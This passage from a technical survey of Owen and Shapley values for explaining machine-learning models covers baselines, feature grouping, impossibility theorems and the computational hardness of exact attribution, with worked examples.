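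Calvo and Gutiérrez defend the two-step Shapley value with a principle of solidarity, which says that if a player outside a group joins or leaves the game, all the group's members should gain or lose the same amount. The Owen value violates this principle. In one version of their example, the worth of a coalition is the smaller of two sums. Player 1 adds 0.9 to the left sum, player 2 adds 0.9 to the right sum, and player 3 adds 0.1 to each. With the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$, the Owen values are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. If a fourth player joins in a group of its own and adds 0.1 to the left sum, it receives 0 and the pair still gets 0.9 in total, but player 1 drops to 0.425 and player 2 rises to 0.475. The two-step Shapley value leaves both at 0.45. That may well be better for a married couple, the comparison Calvo and Gutiérrez draw. For a model's inputs, it would hide that the fourth input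 can replace some of what the first supplies and can combine with the second.

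## What the axioms leave open

Owen's axioms determine the attribution only after an analyst has chosen a value function and a partition of the features. Researchers disagree about both choices. Some critics argue that, whatever the choices, the resulting values are unsuited to the questions people usually try to answer with them.

### One model, two attributions

Take a model with two features, both normally distributed in the data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is $\rho$. The model ignores the second one:

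$$f(x_1, x_2) = 12\,x_1$$

The input to explain is $(1,1)$, where the output is 12 and the average output is 0. Under the marginal expectation, $v(\{1\}) = 12$ and $v(\{2\}) = 0$, so the Shapley values are $(12, 0)$. Under the conditional expectation, $x_2 = 1$ is evidence about $x_1$, which averages $\rho$ among such records. Now $v(\{2\}) = 12\rho$, and the Shapley values are

$$(12 - 6\rho,\; 6\rho)$$

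With $\rho = 0.9$ this is $(6.6, 5.4)$, so feature 2 gets almost half the credit even though the model never uses it. The null player axiom doesn't rule this out, because feature 2 does change the conditional $v$. Owen values give the same result, since with two features every partition gives the Shapley values.

The case for the conditional version is that its attributions change little when a retrained model makes almost the same predictions. Suppose the new model is $6x_1 + 6x_2$. If $\rho$ is close to 1, its predictions on real data are almost the same as the old model's. The marginal attributions still change from $(12,0)$ to $(6,6)$, while the conditional ones barely change. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, study a family of such models and prove more generally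 that the root-mean-square difference between two models' conditional Shapley values never exceeds that between their predictions. When features depend strongly on each other, marginal values can have no such bound.

With marginal attributions, retraining a model could change the stated reasons for its decisions even when the decisions stay the same. This matters to the authors' employer, a US lender, because lenders retrain their models periodically and American law requires them to tell rejected applicants the reasons.

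*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a formal version in the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one model relies on feature 1 and an equally accurate model relies on feature 2, a faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each model, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Keeping both properties means leaving the pair unranked, which gives up completeness. Reporting a single total for a group of collinear features is one way to do that.

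Miroshnikov and colleagues think the conditional game suits a scientist who wants to understand the data, and the marginal game suits someone who has to explain the model. That seems right, but it is awkward for the lender, which has to explain the model and would also like stable reasons. The conditional game is also harder to compute, and with many features there is rarely enough data to estimate it.

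Value functions can also answer questions about more than one prediction. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, arrange them from local to global. In their insurance example, the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium can differ from those that explain the variation across the whole portfolio. (Their "Shapley-Owen values" measure the joint contributions of sets of features and are not Owen values.)

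### Inputs that never occur

Fixed baselines and marginal expectations both feed the model combinations of values that may never occur in the data. Miroshnikov and colleagues illustrate this problem with continuous features, but it also arises with two binary sensors that read $(0,0)$ in half the records and $(1,1)$ in the other half. Suppose a network outputs 12 for the input $(1,0)$ and 0 for everything else. At $(1,1)$, the marginal expectation gives $v(\{1\}) = 6$, because half the draws combine $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$. The Shapley values are $(3,-3)$, even though the network outputs 0 on every record.

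Hertel and colleagues describe problems with two ways of filling in missing features for a model that forecasts electricity demand. Sampling the missing features independently can put Friday noon straight after Monday midnight, or produce 30°C in winter. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its output for them can be arbitrary. A fixed baseline of an ordinary day for the holiday feature always gives zero credit to the fact that a day is not a holiday, and no baseline makes sense for the day of the week.

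In images, the usual baselines are visible objects. Grey or black patches can create edges that the network responds to, and blurring leaves the coarse shapes in place. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show how badly a wrong baseline can distort even a simple function. With their free constant set to 12, the function is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 12\,(x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$$

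and the input is $(3,4)$, where the output is 12. With the baseline $(2,3)$, resetting either feature turns the product off. The game is $12\,u_{\{1,2\}}$, and each feature gets 6. With the baseline $(1,1)$, the output at the baseline is 24 and the game becomes

$$v - v(\varnothing) = -48\,u_{\{1\}} - 36\,u_{\{2\}} + 72\,u_{\{1,2\}}$$

The Shapley values are now $(-12, 0)$. One interaction has turned into three terms that largely cancel.

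Ren and colleagues propose learning the baseline that gives the simplest decomposition. They compare methods using a ratio based on how many interactions a baseline fails to remove and how many new ones it creates, so lower is better.

| Treatment of missing pixels | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
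| Conditional distribution | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learned baselines are optimized for simple decompositions, which the ratio favors. The other rows are more informative. The mean does well on digits but worst on photographs, so a baseline can only be judged for a particular network and dataset. Ren and colleagues also use this point to answer the complaint about unrealistic inputs, since an input that looks strange to a person may not trigger anything abnormal in the network. A reasonable-looking input, meanwhile, may still contain much of the original information.

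Another answer is that strange inputs are sometimes what one wants to know about, as when an engineer who suspects that a sensor may fail wants to know how the network treats $(1,0)$. That justifies the attribution $(3,-3)$ as a warning about the model, but the attribution is still a poor explanation of why the output on a normal record was 0.

Owen values reduce the problem but don't remove it. Every coalition in Owen's formula splits at most one group. If the two sensors form a group, their readings stay together when the formula divides credit between groups or within another group. Mismatched pairs occur only when it divides the sensors' total credit between them.

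### Choosing the groups

Many analysts group features by what they know about them. Naudot and colleagues advise grouping features only when people would naturally interpret or remove them together. They also warn against comparing group scores across partitions, because each partition defines a different game between the groups.

Their main example is a simple fraud classifier with synthetic data. It predicts the type of fraud from signals such as the transaction amount, an odd hour, a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN. For the type "account takeover", they group the location, IP and VPN signals, because all three describe a suspicious login. With this grouping, the Owen values differ from the Shapley values. They then try treating the login signals as a single player, which gives a score for the group but not for each signal in it.

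Naudot and colleagues present these as answers to different questions, but an analyst who computes Owen values gets both answers, because the quotient property makes the Owen values of the three signals add up to the Shapley value of that single player. The example illustrates how grouping works, but nobody checked whether investigators would understand the classifier better with the grouped explanation.

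When nobody knows which features belong together, the data can suggest groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster features by statistical dependence. Their starting point is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

Here $p(X,Y)$ is the joint probability density, and $p(X)$ and $p(Y)$ are the separate ones. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Correlation lacks this property. If $X$ is symmetric around zero and $Y = X^2$, the correlation is zero even though $X$ determines $Y$. In practice they use the maximal information coefficient, a regularized version of mutual information. The clustering starts with every feature alone and keeps merging the most dependent clusters, and stopping at a chosen level gives a flat partition. (Keeping the whole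 hierarchy leads to nested groups, which a later section covers.)

Choosing where to stop the clustering is still a judgement. The coefficient also compares only two variables at a time, so it can miss dependence among three. For example, suppose two columns are independent fair coin flips and a third records whether they match. Each pair of columns is independent, yet any two determine the third. The clustering also depends only on the data, so it can group two strongly dependent features that the model uses for unrelated purposes. An engineer might prefer to keep those features apart.

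### Why independent groups settle part of the dispute

Grouping by dependence has a further advantage: it can make the choice between marginal and conditional expectations irrelevant for the group totals. Suppose the groups are independent of one another, so that the values in any collection of groups carry no information about the rest. In the quotient game, whole groups are present or missing. With $Q(R)$ again standing for the features in the groups $R$, the conditional expectation is

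$$v(Q(R)) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_{Q(R)} = x_{Q(R)}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{Q(R)},\, X_{N \setminus Q(R)})\big]$$

The second equality holds because all the missing features lie in other groups, so conditioning on the present features doesn't change the distribution of the missing ones. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. The two quotient games are therefore identical, and so are the group totals. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the totals still approximately agree when the groups are weakly dependent.

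The small network from the earlier sections shows how far this goes. Let its two sensors always agree, let feature 3 be independent of them, and let every reading be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Now someone retrains the network and the new version drops sensor 2:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 12 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 - 1)$$

The old and new networks give the same output on every record. At $(1,1,1)$ that output is 12, and the average output is 3, so there are 9 units to divide.

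| Network | Value function | Shapley values | Owen values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, uses both sensors | Marginal or conditional | (2, 2, 5) | (2.25, 2.25, 4.5) |
| New, uses sensor 1 only | Conditional | (2, 2, 5) | (2.25, 2.25, 4.5) |
| New, uses sensor 1 only | Marginal | (4.5, 0, 4.5) | (4.5, 0, 4.5) |

The Owen values give the sensors 4.5 in total in every row. Their Shapley values add up to 4 in the first two rows and 4.5 in the last, so computing Shapley values and summing them afterwards doesn't have the same effect. (It does if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of terms that each involve only one group.)

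How to split credit within the pair remains as disputed as before, so *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) distinguishes marginal Owen values from conditional Owen values. Enlarging the groups, which is tempting because larger groups are easier to make independent, can bring back the whole dispute. If all the features are in one group, the quotient games agree perfectly, but the Owen values are just the Shapley values.

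### Past demand as one group

Hertel and colleagues designed their forecasting model, SHAPformer, to handle groups of features and missing features. It uses a week of hourly electricity demand, along with calendar and weather data, to forecast demand for the next 168 hours. The players are again the demand on each of the past seven days and the other variables, 13 in all for the German grid operator TransnetBW. To treat past demand equally with each other variable, they put the seven days in one group and used Owen's formula.

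SHAPformer also changes how features are removed. It is a transformer, a type of network that combines its inputs using adjustable "attention" weights, and setting an input's weight to zero hides that input completely. During training, each day and each other variable had a 50% chance of being hidden. The model thus learned to forecast from incomplete inputs, so it needs neither a baseline nor sampled values to replace the hidden ones.

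This made the forecast error only slightly higher, at 265.9 megawatts compared with 263.1 for a standard transformer, though training took much longer. Computing an explanation took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a common sampling method applied to the standard model.

Past demand ranks first in SHAPformer's explanations, followed by the day of the week and the hour. It gets much less weight in sampling-based explanations of the standard transformer. This comparison can't isolate what the Owen value contributed, because the models, the treatment of missing inputs and the attribution rules all differ. On synthetic data with a known generating process, SHAPformer came closest to the values treated as correct, though it underrated the month. Hertel and colleagues computed those values as SHAP values that respect the dependencies between features, so the test favours methods that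 follow the conditional view. They acknowledge that other assumptions would justify other explanations.

### Agents instead of features

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison of attribution rules in *Agents That Matter*. They treat the language-model agents in a team as players and the team's success rate as the value. They tested teams of four or five workers, sometimes with a coordinating agent, on four benchmarks covering planning, office work, web research and programming. The teams were small enough for them to compute Shapley and Owen values exactly. They used 100 tasks per benchmark to compute the attributions and another 200 to test the effects of acting on those attributions.

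The agents' rankings hardly depended on the rule used. Rank correlations between the Shapley value, the Owen value and the Myerson value (a related value that accounts for which agents communicate with each other) ranged from 0.76 to 1.0, averaged over benchmarks and types of intervention. Changing the agents in ranked order also led to similar success rates under every rule. A partition can make little difference in such small teams, so these results are weaker evidence about images with thousands of pixels.

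The definition of absence had a clearer effect. An agent, unlike a feature, can actually be removed, but removing a coordinator may stop the whole team from working. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried replacing an agent's underlying model, improving its instructions, and asking another language model to imagine its absence. On the planning benchmark with a coordinator, they measured how evenly the Shapley credit was spread, from 0 (all on one agent) to 1 (perfectly even). The score was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced the agents' models. Owen values showed a broadly similar pattern. The imagined absences were a poor substitute for real ones and usually overestimated how well the reduced team would do.

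One of their teams had a pair of agents with identical roles, like the two sensors. Removing one agent at a time gave near-zero scores to most of that team, and the rank correlation with the Shapley value fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. In teams with one indispensable member, removing agents one at a time worked nearly as well as the full calculation. Across the benchmarks, this method needed 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

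### What attributions can't tell about nearby inputs

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Two models with one feature show why this is unsafe:

$$f(x) = 12x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = \min(24x,\; 24 - 12x)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both output 12 at $x = 1$ and 0 at the baseline $x = 0$, so efficiency forces the attribution to be 12 for both. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$.

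Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general result about methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is their name for efficiency, with the baseline output averaged over a distribution of baselines. A linear method, in their sense, treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions: feature $j$ gets what it would get if its own function were the whole model. Now consider any test that uses only the attributions to decide between two ways the model might behave near $x$. The theorem is

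$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where both are worst cases over the models in question. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is there. Ignoring the model and tossing a coin does equally well.

The proof extends the construction with $f$ and $g$. For any behaviour near $x$, the function can be changed further away so that its average over the baseline distribution produces any chosen attribution. This requires a model class rich enough to contain the changed functions, such as ordinary ReLU networks, and a baseline distribution that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of $x$.

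Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies to Owen values computed with a fixed baseline or the marginal expectation. These values satisfy efficiency by axiom, and they are also linear in the sense the result requires. If the model is a sum $\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ adds $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$ to every coalition, so its Owen value, a weighted average of these contributions, is that same number for any partition. Looking only at group totals doesn't avoid the result, because Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a version for several features at once, in which all their attributions can take any prescribed values.

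Conditional Owen values are a partial exception because they aren't linear in this sense when features depend on each other, as the credit of $6\rho$ for an unused feature shows. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional values but leave the proof to future work. When features are independent, conditional and marginal values are equal, so the existing proof covers both.

A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice, so the paper also reports experiments with ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image experiments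 used a version of SHAP that masks blocks of pixels together, which is the closest the paper comes to testing grouped values.

The best reply is that the 12 units for $g$ correctly account for the difference between $g(1)$ and $g(0)$, and that an attribution was never meant to show what happens near $x = 1$. Neither the Shapley nor the Owen value answers that local question, so someone who wants to know should evaluate the model there, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if the model doesn't change too steeply.

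*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed. This supports reporting the group totals more than it supports the second step of the Owen value, which divides each total among single features.

### Relevant features with no credit

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a different objection based on logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones. *A Refutation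 of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can score higher than a relevant one.

With a numerical output, two binary features are enough to produce the problem. Let

$$f(1,0) = f(1,1) = 12, \qquad f(0,1) = 16, \qquad f(0,0) = 0$$

and explain the input $(1,1)$. Feature 1 alone guarantees the output 12, so it is relevant and feature 2 is not. If all four inputs are equally likely, then $v(\varnothing) = 10$, $v(\{1\}) = 12$, $v(\{2\}) = 14$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 12$. The Shapley values are $(0, 2)$, so the irrelevant feature gets everything. With the fixed baseline $(0,0)$ they are $(4, 8)$, which is hardly better.

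Grouping the features doesn't fix this. If we add a third feature that the model ignores and partition the three in any way, features 1 and 2 still arrive in either order equally often, so their Owen values equal their Shapley values.

Relevance may not be the right standard. Feature 2 makes no difference when feature 1 is fixed at 1 but a large difference when feature 1 is 0, and an average over coalitions includes that case by design. Naudot and colleagues examine a related expectation, that the sign of a feature's score should match the sign of the effect of adding it last. They prove that Owen values meet this expectation when adding a feature always raises $v$, but can fail to otherwise.

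Marques-Silva and Huang, in later work with Olivier Létoffé, blame the value function rather than the Shapley value, and Naudot and colleagues agree. To see why, let $v(S)$ instead be 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient and 0 if they aren't. In the example, feature 1 now gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In general, an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it is a null player, and both the Shapley and the Owen value give it nothing. A relevant feature does so at least once, and adding it never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so its Shapley value is positive.

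A relevant feature can have an Owen value of zero. If any two of three features are sufficient, all three are relevant. But the new game then has the same form as the earlier one, where feature 3 got nothing because features 1 and 2 formed a group.

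## The cost of exact computation, and where it is feasible

Once an analyst has chosen a value function and a partition, computing an exact attribution requires only arithmetic and runs of the model, but it can take too many runs to be practical.

### Counting coalitions

The Shapley formula for feature $i$ has one term for every coalition that $i$ can join. Each of the other $n-1$ features is either in the coalition or not, so there are $2^{n-1}$ terms. Each term uses two values of $v$, one with $i$ and one without. The small network from the earlier sections has 4 terms per feature, while a model with 100 features has $2^{99}$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$, per feature.

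Owen's double sum has fewer terms, because the features outside $i$'s own group come and go in whole groups. With $m$ groups, and $g$ features in the group that contains $i$, the number of coalitions that $i$ can join is

$$2^{m-1} \cdot 2^{g-1} = 2^{m+g-2}$$

The table shows what this means for 100 features in groups of equal size.

| Number of groups | Features per group | Coalitions each feature can join |
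|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $2^{99}$, about $6 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 2 | 50 | $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$ |
| 5 | 20 | $2^{23}$, about 8.4 million |
| 10 | 10 | $2^{18}$, or 262,144 |
| 20 | 5 | $2^{23}$, about 8.4 million |
| 50 | 2 | $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$ |
| 100 | 1 | $2^{99}$, about $6 \times 10^{29}$ |

Ten groups of ten is the cheapest flat partition. For equal groups, $m \cdot g = n$, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best choice is therefore $m = g = \sqrt{n}$, which gives $2^{2\sqrt{n}-2}$ coalitions. Unequal groups can't beat this for every feature. The largest group has at least $n/m$ members, so each of its features can join at least $2^{m + n/m - 2}$ coalitions, which is never below $2^{2\sqrt{n}-2}$. (A feature that is alone in its group can be much cheaper, but the features in the big groups pay for it.)

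Features share most of these model runs. With ten groups of ten features, 1,024 coalitions keep every group whole and 5,232,640 split exactly one group, so about 5.2 million values of $v$ are enough to compute the Owen values of all 100 features. At a million runs per second, this takes about five seconds, while computing the exact Shapley values would take about 40 quadrillion years.

Grouping rules out almost all coalitions, but the number that remain is still exponential in $\sqrt{n}$. With 400 features in 20 groups of 20, each feature can join $2^{38}$ coalitions, about 275 billion. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and dividing them into 28 groups of 28 leaves $2^{54}$ coalitions for each pixel, about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$.

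In practice, features are grouped by meaning or by dependence in the data, and the resulting group sizes rarely minimize computation. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* gives the example of 200 features in 30 groups. The quotient game alone has $2^{30}$ coalitions, over a billion, and evaluating them gives only the group totals. At least one group must have seven or more features, and each feature in it can join at least $2^{35}$ coalitions, about 34 billion. Using 14 groups of 14 or 15 features would reduce the maximum per feature to $2^{27}$, about 134 million, but an analyst would have to merge groups that don't belong together.

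Some partitions don't reduce the number of coalitions to evaluate. In the electricity forecaster of Hertel and colleagues, seven days of past demand form one group, and each of six other variables is its own group. Every coalition splits at most one group, because only one group has more than one member. Computing the Owen values for all the features therefore requires all $2^{13}$, or 8,192, coalitions, as the Shapley values would. With only 13 players, the amount of computation didn't matter.

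The number of model runs per coalition depends on the value function. A fixed baseline needs one run per coalition, while the marginal expectation needs one for every record in a background dataset. Summing over all coalitions then gives values that are exact only with respect to that dataset. *Approximation of group explainers* proves that, when these values are used as estimates for the population the records come from, their error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records.

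Nesting groups inside groups reduces the number of evaluations further. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives a count of 4,096 evaluations for 50 features in a hierarchy of 2, 5 and 5 branches. Balanced trees can make the count polynomial, as explained in the next section.

### Slow methods and hard problems

These counts apply to listing the coalitions and adding up the terms, which some models don't require. In a linear model, the Shapley and Owen values of feature $i$ are both $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, however many features there are.

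A method that can run the model but not look inside it has no such shortcut. If it skips a coalition, its answer can't depend on $v$ for that coalition, but every feature's Shapley value does, because the formula gives every coalition a nonzero weight. Owen values likewise depend on every coalition that splits at most one group, so the method can't skip any of those. A single ReLU unit is enough to cause this problem, since it can output 1 for one chosen coalition and 0 for all the others.

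Someone who has the network's weights knows more than that, and could perhaps do better. Whether the weights help is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the running time of the best possible method grows with the size of the problem. Theorists call a method efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, analyzed how hard exact Shapley values are to compute for several types of model. With a fixed baseline or the marginal expectation, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear models, decision trees, and collections of trees whose outputs are added together. Computing them is hard even for a single decision tree if the value function is the conditional expectation. It is also hard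 for collections of trees that vote on a class, even with a fixed baseline, which is the simplest value function.

The difference between adding and voting comes from the additivity axiom. If a model adds up the outputs of its trees, one can explain each tree separately and add up the attributions. A majority vote compares the sum with a threshold, so the attributions of the separate trees no longer add up to the attribution of the vote. Owen values are additive too, so one can also compute them tree by tree when the model is a sum.

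The proof for voting trees reduces the satisfiability problem to computing a Shapley value. The satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every one of a formula's $c$ clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and it has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Marzouk and colleagues build one tree per clause, which votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature is present. They add $c-1$ trees that always vote 0, so a majority requires all $c$ clause trees to vote 1. The input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so each coalition corresponds to an assignment in which present features are true and missing ones are false. The extra feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

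### Counting solutions with the efficiency axiom

Satisfiability belongs to the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check given a solution. The class coNP contains those whose "no" answers are quick to check. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting problems that correspond to NP questions, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since anyone who knows the number of solutions also knows whether any exist. These hardness results assume that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

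Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, credit this result to a 2022 paper by Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues. For the marginal expectation, the efficiency axiom gives a quick way to see it. Let $f$ be a network that outputs 0 or 1 for $n$ binary features, and let all $2^n$ inputs be equally likely. The Shapley values sum to the output minus the average output:

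$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = f(x) - \frac{\text{number of inputs } z \text{ with } f(z) = 1}{2^n}$$

The Shapley values add up to $f(x)$ minus the network's average output over all inputs. Anyone who can compute them can therefore run the network once to get $f(x)$ and solve for the number of inputs with output 1. Small networks can encode logical formulas, so this would count the satisfying assignments of any formula. Marzouk and colleagues use the same identity in a proof about recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time.

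The argument applies unchanged to Owen values. They satisfy efficiency under every partition, so the same number can be computed from their sum. No choice of groups can therefore make the marginal version easy to compute for networks in general.

The difficulty in this argument arguably comes more from the value function than from the sum over coalitions. The average output, $v(\varnothing)$, is a count of solutions divided by $2^n$, so it is already hard to compute. In practice, people average over a few hundred records or use a fixed baseline, which makes each $v(S)$ quick to compute. With a fixed baseline, the values sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which takes only two runs of the network, so knowing this sum doesn't help solve a hard counting problem. A hardness proof for this case must show that the sum over coalitions is itself hard to compute.

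### A voting game inside one neuron

Marzouk and colleagues found it using voting games. In a weighted majority game, player $j$ has $a_j$ votes. A coalition wins and is worth 1 if its votes reach a quota $q$; otherwise it loses and is worth 0. A dummy, or null player, never turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

Dummies can be hard to spot. In the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1, with a quota of 12. Luxembourg was a dummy because the other countries all had even numbers of votes. Any coalition without Luxembourg therefore had either at least 12 votes or at most 10, so one extra vote never changed whether it met the quota.

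Games with many players and large numbers of votes may have no such pattern. A player with one vote is a dummy if and only if no set of the other players has exactly $q-1$ votes. Deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is NP-complete (among the hardest problems in NP), and recognizing dummies is coNP-complete. *Shapley Meets Shapley* (2013) states the equivalent result that even checking whether a player's Shapley value is above zero is NP-complete in weighted voting games.

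A single artificial neuron can imitate such a game. Let the input be all ones and the baseline all zeros, so that present features are 1 and missing ones 0, and let

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(2L \cdot \big(\textstyle\sum_j a_j x_j - q + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big), \qquad L = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Votes are whole numbers, so the inner bracket is at least $1/2$ for a winning coalition and at most $-1/2$ for a losing one. The neuron therefore outputs at least $1-\varepsilon$ for winning coalitions and at most $\varepsilon$ for losing ones.

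Suppose that player $i$ is a dummy. Adding $i$ to a coalition never changes whether the coalition wins, so the outputs with and without $i$ lie in the same narrow band, and no marginal contribution of $i$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The Shapley value of $i$ is an average of these contributions, so it can't exceed $\varepsilon$ either.

If player $i$ is not a dummy, at least one coalition goes from losing to winning when $i$ joins, and the output rises by at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. None of the other contributions are negative. The smallest weight in the Shapley formula is $1/C$, where

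$$C = n\binom{n-1}{\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor}$$

so $\phi_i$ is at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/C$. This is larger than $\varepsilon$ whenever $\varepsilon < 1/(C+2)$. (Marzouk and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $1/(C+1)$, which is marginally too large for this step. The smaller value leaves the rest of their proof unchanged.) With such an $\varepsilon$, comparing $\phi_i$ with $\varepsilon$ settles whether player $i$ is a dummy. The number $C$ grows slightly faster than $2^n$, but only its logarithm enters the neuron's weights, so writing the neuron down takes little space.

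A polynomial-time method for computing the exact Shapley values of one sigmoid neuron with a fixed baseline would thus solve a coNP-complete problem. Two ReLU units can reproduce the voting game exactly. If $s$ is the number of votes in a coalition, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-q+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-q)$ is 1 when $s \ge q$ and 0 otherwise. Since computing Shapley values in weighted voting games is #P-complete, computing them exactly is #P-hard even for a network with two ReLU units and a fixed baseline.

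How much this matters in practice depends on the precision needed. For 20 players, $C$ is about 1.8 million, so the proof for the neuron depends on telling whether a Shapley value is above or below roughly 0.0000005. The proof doesn't rule out a fast method that is accurate to 1%, and the sampling methods in a later section can reach that accuracy.

A single neuron's Shapley values are hard to compute exactly only if its weights have many digits. The neuron's output depends on a coalition only through its total votes, so one can go through the players one by one and keep a table that counts the coalitions of each size and total. With 100 players who have at most 127 votes each, the table has about 1.3 million entries, and the Shapley values follow directly from it. *Linearly representable games and pseudo-polynomial calculation of the Shapley value* (2022) explains why this doesn't contradict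 the hardness result. The method's running time is polynomial in the numbers themselves, but the size of the problem is measured in digits, and a number is exponentially larger than its count of digits.

The table method also works for Owen values, using two tables. The first covers the other groups, treating each as a single player that casts all its members' votes. The second covers the members of $i$'s own group. Every coalition in Owen's formula combines one entry from each table.

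### Passing the hardness on to Owen values

When every feature is its own group, the Owen value equals the Shapley value, which is why *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) calls it a "coalitional Shapley value". A method that computed Owen values quickly for every partition would therefore also compute Shapley values quickly, so the hardness results for a fixed baseline apply to such a method.

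Owen values don't become easy to compute for more useful partitions, such as $\sqrt{n}$ groups of $\sqrt{n}$ features. This follows from a short derivation (not a published theorem) that uses the coefficients $c_T$ of the unanimity games. Under the Owen value, each member $i$ of $T$ receives $c_T / (m_T \, |B(i) \cap T|)$, where $m_T$ is the number of groups that $T$ touches and $|B(i) \cap T|$ is the number of members of $T$ in $i$'s own group $B(i)$. A feature that the network ignores never belongs to a set $T$ with a nonzero coefficient. Adding such null features doesn't change the other features' values, so we can use them as padding.

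If each feature of the voting neuron is put in its own group and the groups are padded with inputs of weight zero, every set $T$ with nonzero $c_T$ contains at most one feature from each group. Then $m_T = |T|$ and $|B(i) \cap T| = 1$ for each $i$ in $T$, so each member of $T$ receives $c_T/|T|$, its Shapley share. The original features' Owen values in the padded neuron therefore equal their Shapley values in the original neuron. With 50 original features and 49 null features added to each group, the padded neuron has 2,500 inputs in 50 groups of 50. This is the flat partition that needs the least computation, but computing its Owen values is still as hard as computing the Shapley values of the 50 original features.

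The same construction works for every other flat partition. If $n$ features form $m$ groups and the largest group has $g$ members, then $m \cdot g \ge n$, so either $m$ or $g$ is at least $\sqrt{n}$. If $m$ is, the hard neuron's features can go into $\sqrt{n}$ separate groups, one in each, as above. If $g$ is, they can all go into the largest group. Then $m_T = 1$ and $|B(i) \cap T| = |T|$, and each share is again $c_T/|T|$. Either way, a network with $n$ inputs can encode a hard problem with about $\sqrt{n}$ players. The number of inputs is then about the square of the number of players, so the network's size stays polynomial. Flat groups make exact computation much faster, as the table above shows, but they can't make it polynomial for networks in general unless P = NP.

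Because exact computation is so demanding, people who use Owen values often estimate them. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026), for example, treats the features of an event in a changing network as a group and approximates both steps of the calculation, the division of credit between groups and within them.

### Narrow networks with two-valued weights

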